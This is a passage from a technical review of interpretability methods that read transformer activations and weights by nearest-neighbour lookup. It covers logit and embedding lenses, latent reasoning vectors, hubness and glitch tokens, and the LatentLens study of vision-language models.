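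Readable lists can also mislead, because there are so many to choose from. In *Inspecting Head Behavior through Pattern Projections*, McCormick looked up four words in each of 48 heads of BERT, which gave 192 lists, and then tried more words on two of the heads. One of these heads linked "drive" to "disk", "disc" and "flash", which suggests that it attends to context that clarifies the word. For "sofa", the same head returned "ha", "da" and "um". Another head's list for "couch" began with "couch", "sofa" and "lagoon", with cosines of 0.23, 0.20 and 0.17, so the scores hardly separate the synonym "sofa" from the unrelated "lagoon".

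### Reading weights without running the model

The same lookup works on the model's weights, since many of them form vectors of the same size as the residual stream. A feed-forward neuron, for example, has a vector of input weights and a vector of output weights. The tokens closest to its input weights suggest what activates the neuron, and those closest to its output weights suggest which predictions it changes. McCormick found a neuron in GPT-2 that links "baseball" to "player".

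Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended this idea to all the main weights of a transformer. For an attention head, they combined the value and output matrices into one matrix W_VO and scored pairs of tokens:

score(i, j) = e_iᵀ W_VO e_j.

A high score means that attending to token i tends to raise the logit of token j. GPT-2's vocabulary gives about 2.5 billion pairs, so they examined only the 50 highest-scoring pairs for each selected head. Some heads linked parts of words, while others specialised in gender, geography or a particular topic.

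They also compared the 100 tokens closest to each feed-forward neuron's input weights in GPT-2 medium with the 100 closest to its output weights. For about 5% of neurons, the two lists shared at least 15 tokens. Two random lists of 100 would share 0.2 tokens on average, so the overlap in these neurons is a real pattern. The published examples came from that 5%, so they don't show what a typical neuron looks like.

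In another test, training GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative changed its weights in ways that often matched words like "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". The matches appeared for weights that read from the residual stream but not for those that write to it, although the method should suit the writing weights at least as well.

If the vocabulary is a common language for models, it should also let us translate activations between them. Dar and colleagues used it to connect the lower part of GPT-2 medium to the last layers of a smaller GPT-2 trained on film reviews. The combined model reached about 70% accuracy with 3 of 11 random seeds and did no better than chance (50%) with the other eight. The vocabulary therefore captures some of what the models share, but not reliably enough to replace a trained translation.

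*Exploring vocabulary alignment of neurons in Llama-3.2-1B* (2025) applies the method to a newer model. It ranks tokens by the size of their dot product with each neuron's output weights. These are some of the first 20 neurons in layer 13:

| Neuron | Highest score | Closest tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.312 | " coming", " Coming", "Coming" |
| 14 | 0.225 | " det", "det", " Det" |
| 1 | 0.107 | "orgia", "iy", "sian" |
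| 13 | 0.087 | " disconnected", " connection", "connect" |
| 0 | 0.080 | "hazi", "unders", " Lak" |

The study uses the highest score to measure how closely a neuron matches the vocabulary, and finds that the strongest matches are mostly in later layers. This fits the general pattern, because later layers influence the output more directly. But the score doesn't measure how meaningful a list is. Neuron 13 scores lower than neuron 1, even though its list has a clear theme and neuron 1's doesn't. The ranking also ignores the sign of the dot product, so the list for neuron 6 doesn't show whether the neuron promotes or suppresses "coming".

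### Learned prompts

A learned prompt, or soft prompt, is a series of vectors that take the place of token embeddings at the start of the input. Training adjusts these vectors directly, leaving the model itself unchanged, so that the model performs a particular task. Krojer and colleagues cite 2021 work by Lester and others as an early use of the embedding lens on such prompts.

Learned prompts enter the model where token embeddings normally would, so the embedding lens is a natural choice for reading them, but nothing in ordinary training keeps them close to real tokens. If the closest token has a cosine of 0.3, that token's direction accounts for 9% (0.3²) of the prompt vector's squared length, and the other 91% could be what makes the prompt work. A more direct test of whether the vector acts like a word would be to replace it with the closest token embedding and see whether the model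 can still do the task.

### Continuous reasoning vectors

Most reasoning models write out their intermediate steps as text. Some experimental models instead feed the final-layer vector at one position back in as the input at the next, without turning it into a token. Coconut trains such models by gradually replacing written steps with vectors, while CODI trains them on written and vector reasoning together. Because these vectors come from the final layer, the logit lens is the obvious tool for reading them.

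*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) gives an example from a Coconut version of GPT-2. In the problem, a crossword takes Carmen 10 minutes and a sudoku takes 5, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70.

| Vector | Some of the highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | "3", "10" |
| 2 | "30", "20" |
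| 3 | An end marker, "whereas" |
| 4 | "5", "8" |
| 5 | "40", "44" |
| 6 | "30", an end marker |
| 7 | "70", "74" |

To check how common this is, the researchers searched the top ten tokens of each vector for the numbers in a complete correct solution. They tested GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B, each trained with both methods. When the search could also take starting numbers from the question, it found a complete solution for 65% to 93% of the problems the models answered correctly and 24% to 36% of those they answered incorrectly. As a control, the researchers searched for five solutions to other problems and found at least one only 2% to 8% of the time.

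The 93% is for the Coconut version of GPT-2. It falls to 65% if the starting numbers must also come from the vectors, and for the other three models it falls to between 8% and 17%. These models mostly store the results of steps rather than the steps themselves, and none of the four often represents operators such as plus and times.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also changed numbers in the questions and checked whether the readings changed accordingly. For the Coconut version of GPT-2, a full solution passed this check in 93% of correctly answered problems when each step needed only one successful change out of three, and in 67% when all three had to succeed. The Llama version of Coconut did up to 49 percentage points worse. These tests show that the numbers read from the activations change with the question, but not that the model uses them to reach its answer.

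In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested that with activation patching. They trained a CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B and gave it problems with two intermediate results. Using the logit lens, they found these results in the third and fifth vectors, but most other readings had low probabilities and were hard to interpret.

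They replaced the third or fifth vector with an average from other problems. Accuracy fell when those problems had different intermediate results, but not when they had the same ones. Replacing the fifth vector also sometimes changed the answer to the one the new value implied, much more often than inserting a random vector did. This is good evidence that the numbers are part of the calculation. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which studies transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, likewise combines logit lens readings with interventions.

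The evidence for treating every reasoning vector as a word is much weaker. In the CODI experiment, replacing the other vectors with averages from other problems had no effect, so they seem to hold little information specific to the problem. On two sets of logic puzzles, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the models nearly always gave the same answers without any reasoning vectors. In such cases, a readable list could describe something the model doesn't need.

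*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) concludes, more optimistically, that the vectors are faithful, compressed versions of written reasoning. It averages small groups of vectors, applies the model's output layer to each average, and measures the probability of the words in the matching written step. But averaging this way assumes that each group corresponds to a step, and the vectors could also contain other information even if the expected words have a high probability.

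*A*-Thought-V2* (2026) plots the activations of a Qwen3.5-9B model and finds that the reasoning vectors form a compact cluster, separate from most text tokens. The model's predictions at these positions are also spread over more tokens. The paper attributes this mainly to training each vector to predict a mixture of the words it replaces. Such a vector may be closer to a blend of several words than to any one of them.

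All this evidence comes from models that learned from written solutions, which may be why their vectors match the vocabulary at all. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the logit lens may work less well on models that learn to reason in vectors without such examples, as do Cywiński and colleagues.

### One token from a fixed list

The lookup can only return single tokens from the model's vocabulary. The tuned lens and the standard Jacobian lens have the same limit, because both end with the unembedding matrix.

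Many things that a model represents have no token of their own. Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into four pieces, so no label is available for the whole word. A model that splits numbers into digits likewise has no token for 22. Dilgren and Wiegreffe had to restrict their test with changed questions to 460 problems in which every number was a single token. Formatting information, such as the 42 characters already on a line in the newline experiments, may not correspond to any word.

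A single token can also be too vague. The label " bank" doesn't show whether the activation represents a river bank or a lender, although attention may have added that information. Image patches often need a phrase to describe them, and Krojer and colleagues found that only 32% had an interpretable match under the embedding lens and 24% under the logit lens. Listing more tokens helps only a little, because a list containing "New", "York" and "Times" wouldn't show whether the activation represents the newspaper or a city and several unrelated words.

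## Neighbours that carry no meaning

A nearest-neighbour lookup returns the closest reference vectors even if none of them has anything to do with the activation. A list can look meaningful by accident. Some tokens also appear in thousands of unrelated lists because of where their vectors lie.

### The score to expect by chance

If two vectors with d coordinates point in random directions, their cosine averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For the 1,280 coordinates of GPT-2-large, that is 0.028. A cosine of 0.12 would be remarkable for one particular pair, but a lookup picks the highest of about 50,000 cosines. The highest of 50,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 4.25 standard deviations above the mean, so even with random vectors the nearest neighbour would have a cosine of about 0.12.

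| Model | Coordinates | Tokens | Standard deviation | Best cosine by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 50,257 | 0.036 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2-large | 1,280 | 50,257 | 0.028 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 128,256 | 0.016 | 0.07 |

The base version of BERT has 768 coordinates and about 30,000 tokens, which also gives a chance level of 0.15. The third word in McCormick's list for "couch" was "lagoon", with a cosine of 0.17, hardly above that level.

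These figures apply to vectors that spread evenly in all directions. If the activations and the reference vectors share a common direction, every cosine is higher, and a score well above the table's last column may still mean nothing.

### Random vectors with readable neighbours

In GPT-2-large, the ten token embeddings closest to a random vector are usually unrelated. One such list contains " female" and " alt", which have a cosine similarity of only 0.06. But for perhaps one random vector in five, many of the ten tokens have something in common. In one case, they were third-person singular verbs. The one-in-five estimate comes from informal inspection, but some coherent lists are to be expected.

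Suppose the closest token to a random vector is a verb with a cosine of 0.12, and a second verb has a cosine of 0.5 with the first. The second verb's cosine with the random vector is then 0.06 on average (0.5 × 0.12), with a standard deviation of 0.024. A token needs a cosine of about 0.10 to reach the top ten, so the second verb has a 5% chance of doing so, compared with 0.02% for an unrelated token. If the vocabulary contains 40 such verbs, about two of them will join the first, and the list will seem to have a theme even though the vector is random.

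The share of readable neighbour lists in a study therefore means little unless the study also reports the share for random vectors, judged in the same way. This applies, for example, to the share of image patches that Krojer and colleagues found interpretable under the embedding lens.

### Concentration of distances

High-dimensional vectors also tend to be almost equally far from each other, an effect known as concentration of distances. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) illustrate this in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* using points with coordinates drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. When the number of dimensions d is large, the distance between two such points averages about √(2d), with a standard deviation of about 1. In 3 dimensions the average is only 2.3, so some pairs are many times further apart than others. In 300 dimensions it is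 24.5, and none of the 10,000 distances in their example was below 20.

Every point still has a nearest neighbour, but the second-nearest is almost as close, so a little noise can change which one is nearest.

### How a vector becomes everyone's neighbour

The k-occurrence of a vector x, written N_k(x), is the number of other vectors that have x among their k nearest neighbours. With n vectors, the neighbour lists have n × k places, so the average k-occurrence is always k. If most neighbour relationships are mutual, nearly all vectors have counts close to k. A hub has a far higher count, which leaves fewer places for the other vectors, and many of them then appear in no list.

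Vectors near the average of the data are likely to become hubs. If the random points above have an average of 0, an ordinary point has a squared length of about d. Two ordinary points are nearly perpendicular, so the squared distance between them is about 2d. A point half as far from the centre has a squared length of about d/4, so its squared distance to an ordinary point is only about 1.25d. In 300 dimensions, this central point is about 19.4 from a typical point, while the closest of 10,000 ordinary points is typically about 21 away. The central point is therefore the nearest neighbour of almost every other point, even though it isn't close to any of them.

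Cosine similarity ignores length, but a vector can still be the nearest neighbour of many unrelated vectors if they all share a direction. Suppose ordinary vectors have a cosine of 0.5 with some common direction and are otherwise unrelated. Two of them have a cosine of about 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5), while a vector that has a cosine of 0.9 with the common direction has a cosine of about 0.45 with each of them. In 1,280 dimensions, the closest of 50,000 ordinary vectors would reach only about 0.34, so the vector with the 0.9 cosine would rank above all of them.

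### Hubs in five language models

Nielsen and colleagues looked for hubs in five models with about 7 billion parameters. They counted a vector as a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others, ten times the average. The table shows the results for unembedding vectors, which were scaled to length 1 and compared by distance. This ranks neighbours in the same order as cosine similarity.

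| Model | Hubs | Highest k-occurrence | Some of the strongest hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 213 | 480 | "neighb", a newline followed by 44 spaces |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 153 | "imonit", newlines followed by spaces |
| OPT-6.7B | 131 | 17,868 | The padding marker, "madeupword0000" |
| Mistral-7B | 42 | 5,908 | Closing brackets from program code |
| Llama-3-8B | 157 | 9,633 | "artisanlib", a fragment of code |

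Most of these hubs are junk tokens that can't be similar in meaning to hundreds of others. How often a token occurs in text doesn't predict whether it is a hub. Without scaling, the largest hubs were neighbours of many more tokens. One token in Llama-3-8B was a neighbour of 75,630 others, more than half the vocabulary, and one in OPT was a neighbour of nearly every token.

Concentration of distances can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo, Mistral and Llama had hubs even though the distances between their unembedding vectors extended down to zero. Pythia's training history is further evidence. By the scaled measure, it had no hubs after 16,000 training steps, 8 after 64,000, and 213 at the end of training, after 143,000. The number of dimensions never changed, so training must have made the geometry uneven.

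Activations also have hubs. Nielsen and colleagues took 50,000 passages of 20 words from each of three text collections and compared the last-layer activations at the final token. On the most varied collection, the number of hubs ranged from 34 in Llama to 201 in Mistral, again by the scaled measure. The strongest hub in any model was a neighbour of 707 passages, so these hubs are much weaker than the strongest ones in the vocabulary. With unscaled distances, the hubs in Pythia included a passage that breaks off in a citation about bin packing and another from an algebra exercise. The hubs were mostly unrelated in meaning to the passages that had them as neighbours.

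### Useful hubs in next-token prediction

Nielsen and colleagues treat next-token prediction as a lookup too. They define the distance between a text and a possible next token as 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. They prove that these distances don't concentrate as the number of dimensions grows, unless the model's predictions approach equal probabilities for all tokens.

There are still about 500 hubs per model and text collection, and they are more extreme than those between passages. In every model, at least one token was among the ten most likely for more than 10,000 of the 50,000 passages. But these hubs are tokens such as "the", "and", the comma and the newline, which really are likely in many places. The hubs also depend on the kind of text. For Pythia's predictions on the varied collection, the hubs' k-occurrence had a rank correlation of 0.71 with token frequency in that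 collection and 0.25 with frequency in a collection of books.

When Pythia's top prediction on the varied collection was a hub, it was correct 39% of the time, compared with 28% for other tokens. Hub predictions were correct more often than others for every model and collection. That makes the hubs reasonable guesses, though frequent tokens may simply be easier to predict.

A logit lens list full of commas and "the" can accurately show what the model would predict. If an embedding lens keeps returning the same code fragment, a hub is the more likely explanation. Nielsen and colleagues expect token embeddings to behave like unembedding vectors, but they tested only unembedding vectors.

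### The discovery of glitch tokens

The best-known case of meaningless neighbours comes from Rumbelow and Watkins's early 2023 work, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. They grouped the token embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J with k-means and looked up the token nearest to the centre of each cluster. Many clusters had a clear theme, but the nearest token often didn't fit it. The same few strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", and they rarely belonged to the cluster whose centre they were nearest to.

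Many of these tokens are among the closest to the centroid, the average of all 50,257 embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed, wrongly, that they had the shortest vectors. When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT output "distribute", and an older GPT-3 model produced evasions or insults in response to some of the other strings. Rumbelow and Watkins searched the whole vocabulary and found 374 problematic tokens, about 133 of which they considered truly weird.

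*SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins's follow-up, describes a lookup that nearly led them to a false conclusion. GPT-3 often answered with " newcom", "senal" or "slaught" when asked to repeat a glitch token. In the open models, the nearest neighbours of these three tokens included many glitch tokens, but almost any other token had a similar list, so the lists did not explain GPT-3's answers. A reader then pointed out that this was a known effect called hubness.

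### Why unseen tokens lie near the average

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, describe glitch tokens as vocabulary entries that are nearly or completely absent from the training data. This can happen because developers build the tokeniser before training the model, often from different text. Many of the strings that Rumbelow and Watkins found seem to come from online shops, game logs and Reddit threads. *Glitch token catalog almost a full clear* counted how many of 20,610 files in a reconstruction of GPT-2's training data contained each token. The rarest tokens overlapped heavily with the known glitch tokens.

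The training rule suggests why such tokens would be near the average. If u_j is token j's unembedding vector, p_j its predicted probability, h the final activation and η the step size, one step of plain gradient descent changes u_j by

η (y_j − p_j) h,

where y_j is 1 if token j comes next and 0 otherwise. For an unseen token y_j is always 0, so every step pushes its vector away from the current activation. Other tokens get similar pushes whenever they don't come next, but they are also pulled towards the activations that precede them. An ordinary vector therefore has a shared part and a part of its own, while an unseen token has little besides the shared part and what remains of its random starting values. In the average over the vocabulary, the individual parts largely cancel and the shared part remains.

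This argument concerns unembedding vectors, but GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its token embeddings. A commenter under *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* thinks this causes much of the odd geometry and doubts that the clustering result would generalise to other models. The result doesn't hold throughout the GPT-2 family, because in GPT-2 XL the glitch tokens tend to be among the furthest from the centroid. Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that differences in the random starting values might explain this.

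If a model has a separate embedding matrix, an unseen token's embedding gets no push at all. Many training recipes also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, give the length after T steps as

|e^(T)| = |e^(0)| × (1 − η_1 λ)(1 − η_2 λ) ... (1 − η_T λ),

where λ is the strength of the decay. In OLMoE-1B-7B, 250 embeddings have shrunk to lengths between 3.2 and 3.5 × 10⁻¹², close to what the formula predicts. None of these tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data. Among 190 open model repositories with separate matrices, 67 had embeddings shorter than 10⁻⁶ for tokens that ordinary text can produce. None of the 101 with a shared matrix did.

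Cosine similarity hides this problem because it ignores vector length. A vector of length 10⁻¹² still has a direction, left over from its random initialisation, and the lookup ranks it the same way as " cat" and " dog". It is safer to remove such vectors from the reference set before the lookup.

Language models still have glitch tokens. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed at least one task on 17% of its tokens, and Qwen3.8-27B did on 12%. These tokens form a much broader category than the original 133, since a model can miscount the characters of a token it has seen often.

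### The shape of GPT-J's embedding space

In *Mapping the semantic void*, Watkins (2023) measured where GPT-J's token embeddings lie. Nearly all have a length of about 2, and their centroid is 1.718 from the origin. Most are about 1 away from the centroid, but roughly 1,000 are closer, some as close as 0.06. Watkins described the cloud as the intersection of two hollow spheres. Commenters replied that such shells are expected, because random points in high dimensions form a thin shell around any reference point. The centroid's distance from the origin still needs explaining, because the average of many unrelated vectors should be close to zero.

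These measurements explain the misleading lists for " newcom". Two ordinary tokens have a cosine of about 1.718²/2², or 0.74, just from their shared component along the centroid. A token at the centroid has a cosine of about 1.718/2, or 0.86, with every ordinary token. To rank higher, an ordinary token would need a cosine of roughly 0.45 with the query once the centroid is subtracted from both. When no ordinary token is that similar, the query's nearest neighbours are glitch tokens.

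Watkins reports a consensus that glitch tokens hardly moved from their random starting values. This can't be the full explanation for GPT-J if those values were scattered around the origin, because dozens of its glitch tokens now lie within 0.1 of the same point, far from the origin. In that case, they must have acquired a large shared component.

The same tokens almost never win when the lookup ranks embeddings by their dot product with a random direction. *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random* took 3 million random directions and recorded which GPT-J embedding had the highest dot product with each. In a control with random embeddings, every token won between 16 and 146 times. With the real embeddings, the most successful token won 1,760 times and 510 tokens never won, including 85 of the 133 weird tokens. The shared part of the embeddings adds the same amount to every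 token's score, so the winner depends on the individual parts, which are very small for glitch tokens. If a token's embedding lies strictly inside the cloud formed by the others, it cannot have the highest dot product with any direction. A model that used this embedding matrix for output could never choose that token as its top prediction.

Watkins also inserted artificial vectors at various distances from the centroid and asked GPT-J to define them as if they were words. At the centroid, the definition was "a person who is not a member of a group". Further out, definitions involving royalty, holes and small round objects became common. When Watkins left the word blank, GPT-J still answered "A person who is a member of a group." The definitions near the centroid may therefore be the model's default answer to that prompt rather than part of a map of basic concepts.

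### Three corrections for hubs

Subtracting the mean works as it does for similarity maps, except that the activations and the reference vectors each need their own mean, μ_h and μ_r:

score(h, r) = cos(h − μ_h, r − μ_r).

Subtracting μ_r would lower the cosine between unrelated tokens in GPT-J from 0.74 to about 0. It would also turn every near-zero embedding into almost exactly −μ_r, creating an artificial cluster, which is another reason to remove these embeddings first.

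Local scaling, which Lihi Zelnik-Manor and Pietro Perona introduced in 2004, compares a distance with what is normal for both vectors:

LS(h, r) = exp(−dist(h, r)² / (σ_h σ_r)).

Here σ_h is the distance from the activation to its k-th nearest reference vector, and σ_r is the distance from the reference vector to its k-th nearest activation in a large sample. A hub is close to many activations, so its σ_r is small, and it must be closer to the activation than a non-hub would be to get the same score.

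Cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS, does the same with cosines. Guillaume Lample and colleagues proposed it in 2018 for translating words between languages:

CSLS(h, r) = 2 cos(h, r) − A(h) − A(r).

A(h) is the average cosine between the activation and its k nearest reference vectors, and A(r) is the average cosine between the reference vector and its k nearest activations. For a single activation A(h) is constant, so only A(r) affects the ranking. In this example all vectors have length 1 and σ_h is 1.1:

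| Token | Cosine | A(r) | 2 cos − A(r) | σ_r | Local scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junk token | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1.04 | 0.38 |
| " harbour" | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.40 |

The junk token has a cosine of 0.45, higher than the 0.40 for " harbour". But the junk token is a hub, so 0.45 is ordinary for it, whereas 0.40 is unusually high for " harbour". Both corrections therefore rank " harbour" first.

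These corrections can also penalise a correct label. If half of the sampled activations come from texts about ships, " harbour" will have a high A(r) and drop in the ranking even where it fits. The corrections would also lower the ranks of "the" and the comma in the logit lens, where they are often right. Nielsen and colleagues recommend reducing hubs when researchers compare passages or vocabulary items, but not in the model's own predictions.

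### A minimum check

Before interpreting a match, a researcher should find out how well meaningless vectors score in the same lookup. Suppose 999 of them go through it, and b of them have a best score at least as high as the activation's. The proportion to report is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + 999).

If none of them scores as high, p is 0.001. Someone who looks up thousands of activations will still get a few p-values that low by chance.

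The result depends on how the researcher makes the meaningless vectors. Random vectors reproduce the chance level in the first table, but they lack the quirks of real activations. Shuffling the activation's coordinates keeps its length and values. However, if the match comes from a rogue dimension, shuffling moves the large value to a coordinate where the reference vectors have ordinary values. The shuffled vectors then score low, so the false match passes the check.

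A stricter version shuffles each coordinate across many activations, taking the first value from one activation, the second from another and so on. The resulting vectors keep each coordinate's usual values, and therefore any shared direction and rogue dimensions, but no longer represent any particular text. It also helps to count how many unrelated activations return the same label. This count is the label's k-occurrence for that sample.

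None of these scores measures whether a list has a theme. To test that, the researcher can mix lists from real activations with lists from meaningless vectors, then ask someone who doesn't know which is which to mark the coherent ones.

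## Looking up an activation among activations from real text

The embedding lens and the logit lens can return only single tokens, so they can't show which kind of " bank" an activation represents. We can avoid this limit by using hidden activations as the reference vectors too. We run the model on a large collection of sentences, store the activation at each position, and label it with its sentence. The lookup then returns a token in context, such as " bank" in "a tree along the bank".

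Suppose the activation at " bank" is the sum of two perpendicular vectors of equal length, one for the token and one for the subject of rivers. Its cosine with the token's vector alone is 0.71, and would be the same if the subject were loans. The rivers activation's cosine with a stored activation at " bank" is 1 if the stored one comes from a text about rivers and 0.5 if the text is about loans, so the lookup can separate the two senses.

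### Neighbours in translation models

Ghader and Monz (2019), in *An Intrinsic Nearest Neighbor Analysis of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, used this kind of lookup to compare a transformer with an older recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time. They trained both to translate between English and German, then ran 100,000 new sentences through each model and stored the activations from the encoder, the part that processes the source sentence. For each occurrence of a word, they found the ten stored activations with the highest cosine similarity, so two occurrences of "deregulation" could have different neighbours.

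Their measure, coverage, is the share of these neighbours that also appear in a second list:

coverage = |N_H ∩ N_E| / |N_H|,

where N_H contains the neighbours of the hidden activation and N_E the ten nearest neighbours of the word's embedding. If three of the ten match, coverage is 30%. In another version, the second list contains the word's synonyms, antonyms, and more general and more specific terms from WordNet or its German counterpart.

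| Second list | Source language | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding neighbours | English | 18% | 37% |
| Embedding neighbours | German | 24% | 33% |
| WordNet relations | English | 24% | 67% |
| WordNet relations | German | 51% | 74% |

In both models, most neighbours of an activation were not neighbours of the embedding. The transformer's neighbours were more often related in meaning, while the recurrent network's were slightly more similar in grammatical structure. A small change in a vector can replace many of its neighbours without removing much information, so Ghader and Monz go too far in reading the 18% as the share of information in the activations that the embeddings already capture. WordNet's synonym sets include the word itself, so other occurrences of the same word may account for part of the last two rows.

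### Building the LatentLens index

Ghader and Monz used large numbers of neighbours to compare two architectures. LatentLens, which Krojer and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, uses neighbours to interpret individual vectors that don't come from words.

The vectors come from vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. A vision encoder turns each patch of an image into a vector, and a small network called a connector converts that vector into the format of a token embedding. The resulting image tokens enter the language model ahead of the text. In the main experiments, Krojer and colleagues trained only the connector, on image captions, so the language model itself had learned only from text. The lookup works as follows:

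1. Take 2.99 million short captions from Visual Genome, a collection of descriptions of image regions, such as "multiple cows standing in a field". The images themselves play no part.
2. Run every caption through the language model and record the activations at eight layers: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and two near the end.
3. For each token at each layer, keep a random sample of at most 20 contexts. This leaves about 2.5 million vectors for 26,862 different tokens.
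4. Compute the cosine similarity between an image token's activation and every stored vector, including those from other layers.
5. Return the captions of the five closest vectors, with the matching token marked.

The limit of 20 stops common tokens from matching more often just because they have more vectors in the index. If the matching token is only part of a word, the tokens next to it in the caption complete the word, so "b", "elf" and "ry" become "belfry". Building the index takes about 13 hours and 26 GB of storage per language model, and a search takes about 29 milliseconds per image.

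### From an image patch to a phrase

One example uses the language model OLMo-7B with the vision encoder CLIP, which divides an image into 576 patches. The connector turns CLIP's vector for one patch into 4,096 numbers, and OLMo processes them through 16 layers. The stored vector closest to the result comes from " building" in the caption "a white and black peaked building with a peaked roof", with a cosine similarity of 0.415.

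The label includes words that come after " building", but OLMo processes text from left to right, so the stored activation there depends only on "a white and black peaked building". The match is therefore not evidence that the image token represents a roof.

If all the vectors pointed in random directions, the highest of 2.5 million cosines would be about 0.08. But text activations tend to share a direction, so a fairer baseline for the score of 0.415 would be the highest scores of unrelated image tokens.

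Krojer and colleagues also tried to improve the match by having GPT-4o rewrite the words before the token. In each of six rounds, GPT-4o wrote 20 variations, and they kept the five with the highest cosines for the next round. The result was "grand arched beige building", with a cosine of 0.463. The cosine rose for 17 of the 20 image tokens they tested, and for seven of them a different token became the closest match. A limit of 20 contexts can therefore exclude a closer label. But the search selects only for cosine, so the new phrase isn't necessarily a more accurate description.

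### Three lenses on fifteen models

To compare LatentLens with the two vocabulary lenses, Krojer and colleagues trained nine vision-language models, one for each pairing of three language models with three vision encoders, and added six existing ones. They looked up 100 random patches at each of several layers and used GPT-5 to judge the five words from each lookup. They gave GPT-5 the image with a red box around the patch and its immediate surroundings, and it judged whether each word named something visible in the box, related to it more abstractly, or described another part of the image. An image token counted as interpretable if at least one word matched in any of these ways.

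Averaged over all models and layers, 68% of image tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, compared with 32% for the embedding lens and 24% for the logit lens.

In the nine trained models, the share for LatentLens was mostly between 60% and 85% at every layer, though it fell to about 53% at the last layer of some OLMo models. The share for the logit lens stayed below 25% in the early layers, then reached 60% to 80% in the OLMo models but rose little in three of the other combinations. The share for the embedding lens depended more on the language model than on the layer. It was 34% to 62% for OLMo, 20% to 50% for Llama 3 and less than 20% for Qwen2. A tuned lens trained on image tokens did worse than the logit lens in three of the four combinations tested and only 1.8 percentage points better in the fourth.

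Results for the six existing models varied more:

| Model | Interpretable with LatentLens |
|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-D | 86% |
| Molmo-72B | 78% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55–62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 33–35% |

The vocabulary lenses typically scored 11% to 35% on these models, but the embedding lens reached 70% on Molmo-72B, nearly as much as LatentLens. Krojer and colleagues attribute this to an OLMo language model inside Molmo-72B, but its developers built it on Qwen2-72B, so the high score is still unexplained. The weak results for the last two models in the table are also unexplained. Size alone can't be the reason, since Molmo-72B is larger than either.

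### How lenient the judge was

Krojer and colleagues checked GPT-5 against their own labels for 1,020 cases. It agreed with the majority of the human labels 84.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa was 0.68, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 51% agreement. The judge is reasonably reliable by this measure, but it used the same generous definition of a match as the human labellers.

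Two of their additional experiments show roughly how generous this test is. After only 100 steps of training the connector, when image tokens should have had little to do with the right words, 12% still counted as interpretable. In the other experiment, they trained a model to say whether an object was at the top or bottom of an image. About 38% of image tokens counted as interpretable, even though the interpretable matches were the same few generic words, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". A hub with a vague enough label could score well on this test.

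The same judge scored all three lenses, so leniency alone can't explain the gap between 68% and 32%. Differences in the labels might explain part of it. The embedding lens's labels come from the whole vocabulary, which includes fragments of code and pieces of words in many languages. LatentLens's labels come only from tokens that people used to describe images, and the judge received its fragments completed into full words. Limiting the embedding lens to the same 26,862 tokens would show how much of the improvement comes from context.

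The experiment on corpus size makes this control more important. It used random samples of the stored vectors in three of the trained models:

| Share of the stored vectors | Interpretable image tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58.4% |
| 1% | 67.3% |
| 10% | 72.5% |
| 100% | 71.6% |

At 0.1%, the index contains only about 2,500 vectors, far fewer than there are token embeddings, so LatentLens's advantage doesn't come from having more vectors to choose from. The slight fall from 72.5% to 71.6% is probably noise. Krojer and colleagues think a smaller corpus mainly makes the descriptions less precise. The percentages can't show this loss of precision, because "building" counts as much as "belfry" for a patch of a bell tower.

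They also can't show whether whole captions are better labels than single words. GPT-5 was given only the words, because with full captions it tended to find connections that weren't there. Krojer and colleagues therefore took 50 matches that GPT-5 had accepted and compared each word with its caption themselves. The preceding words helped in 64% of cases, made no difference in 28% and were misleading or irrelevant in 8%. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and leaves out every match GPT-5 had rejected, where a misleading caption could do the most harm.

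### Why image tokens match the middle layers

Krojer and colleagues found that the closest text matches for image tokens at the model's input usually came from the middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, rather than the first layers. With OLMo-7B and the vision encoder SigLIP, most matches for these tokens came from layer 8. With Qwen2-7B and SigLIP, the closest matches for image tokens from every layer came from layer 16. The index has no vectors from the input, so input tokens could only match a later layer, but the matches also skipped layers 1, 2 and 4.

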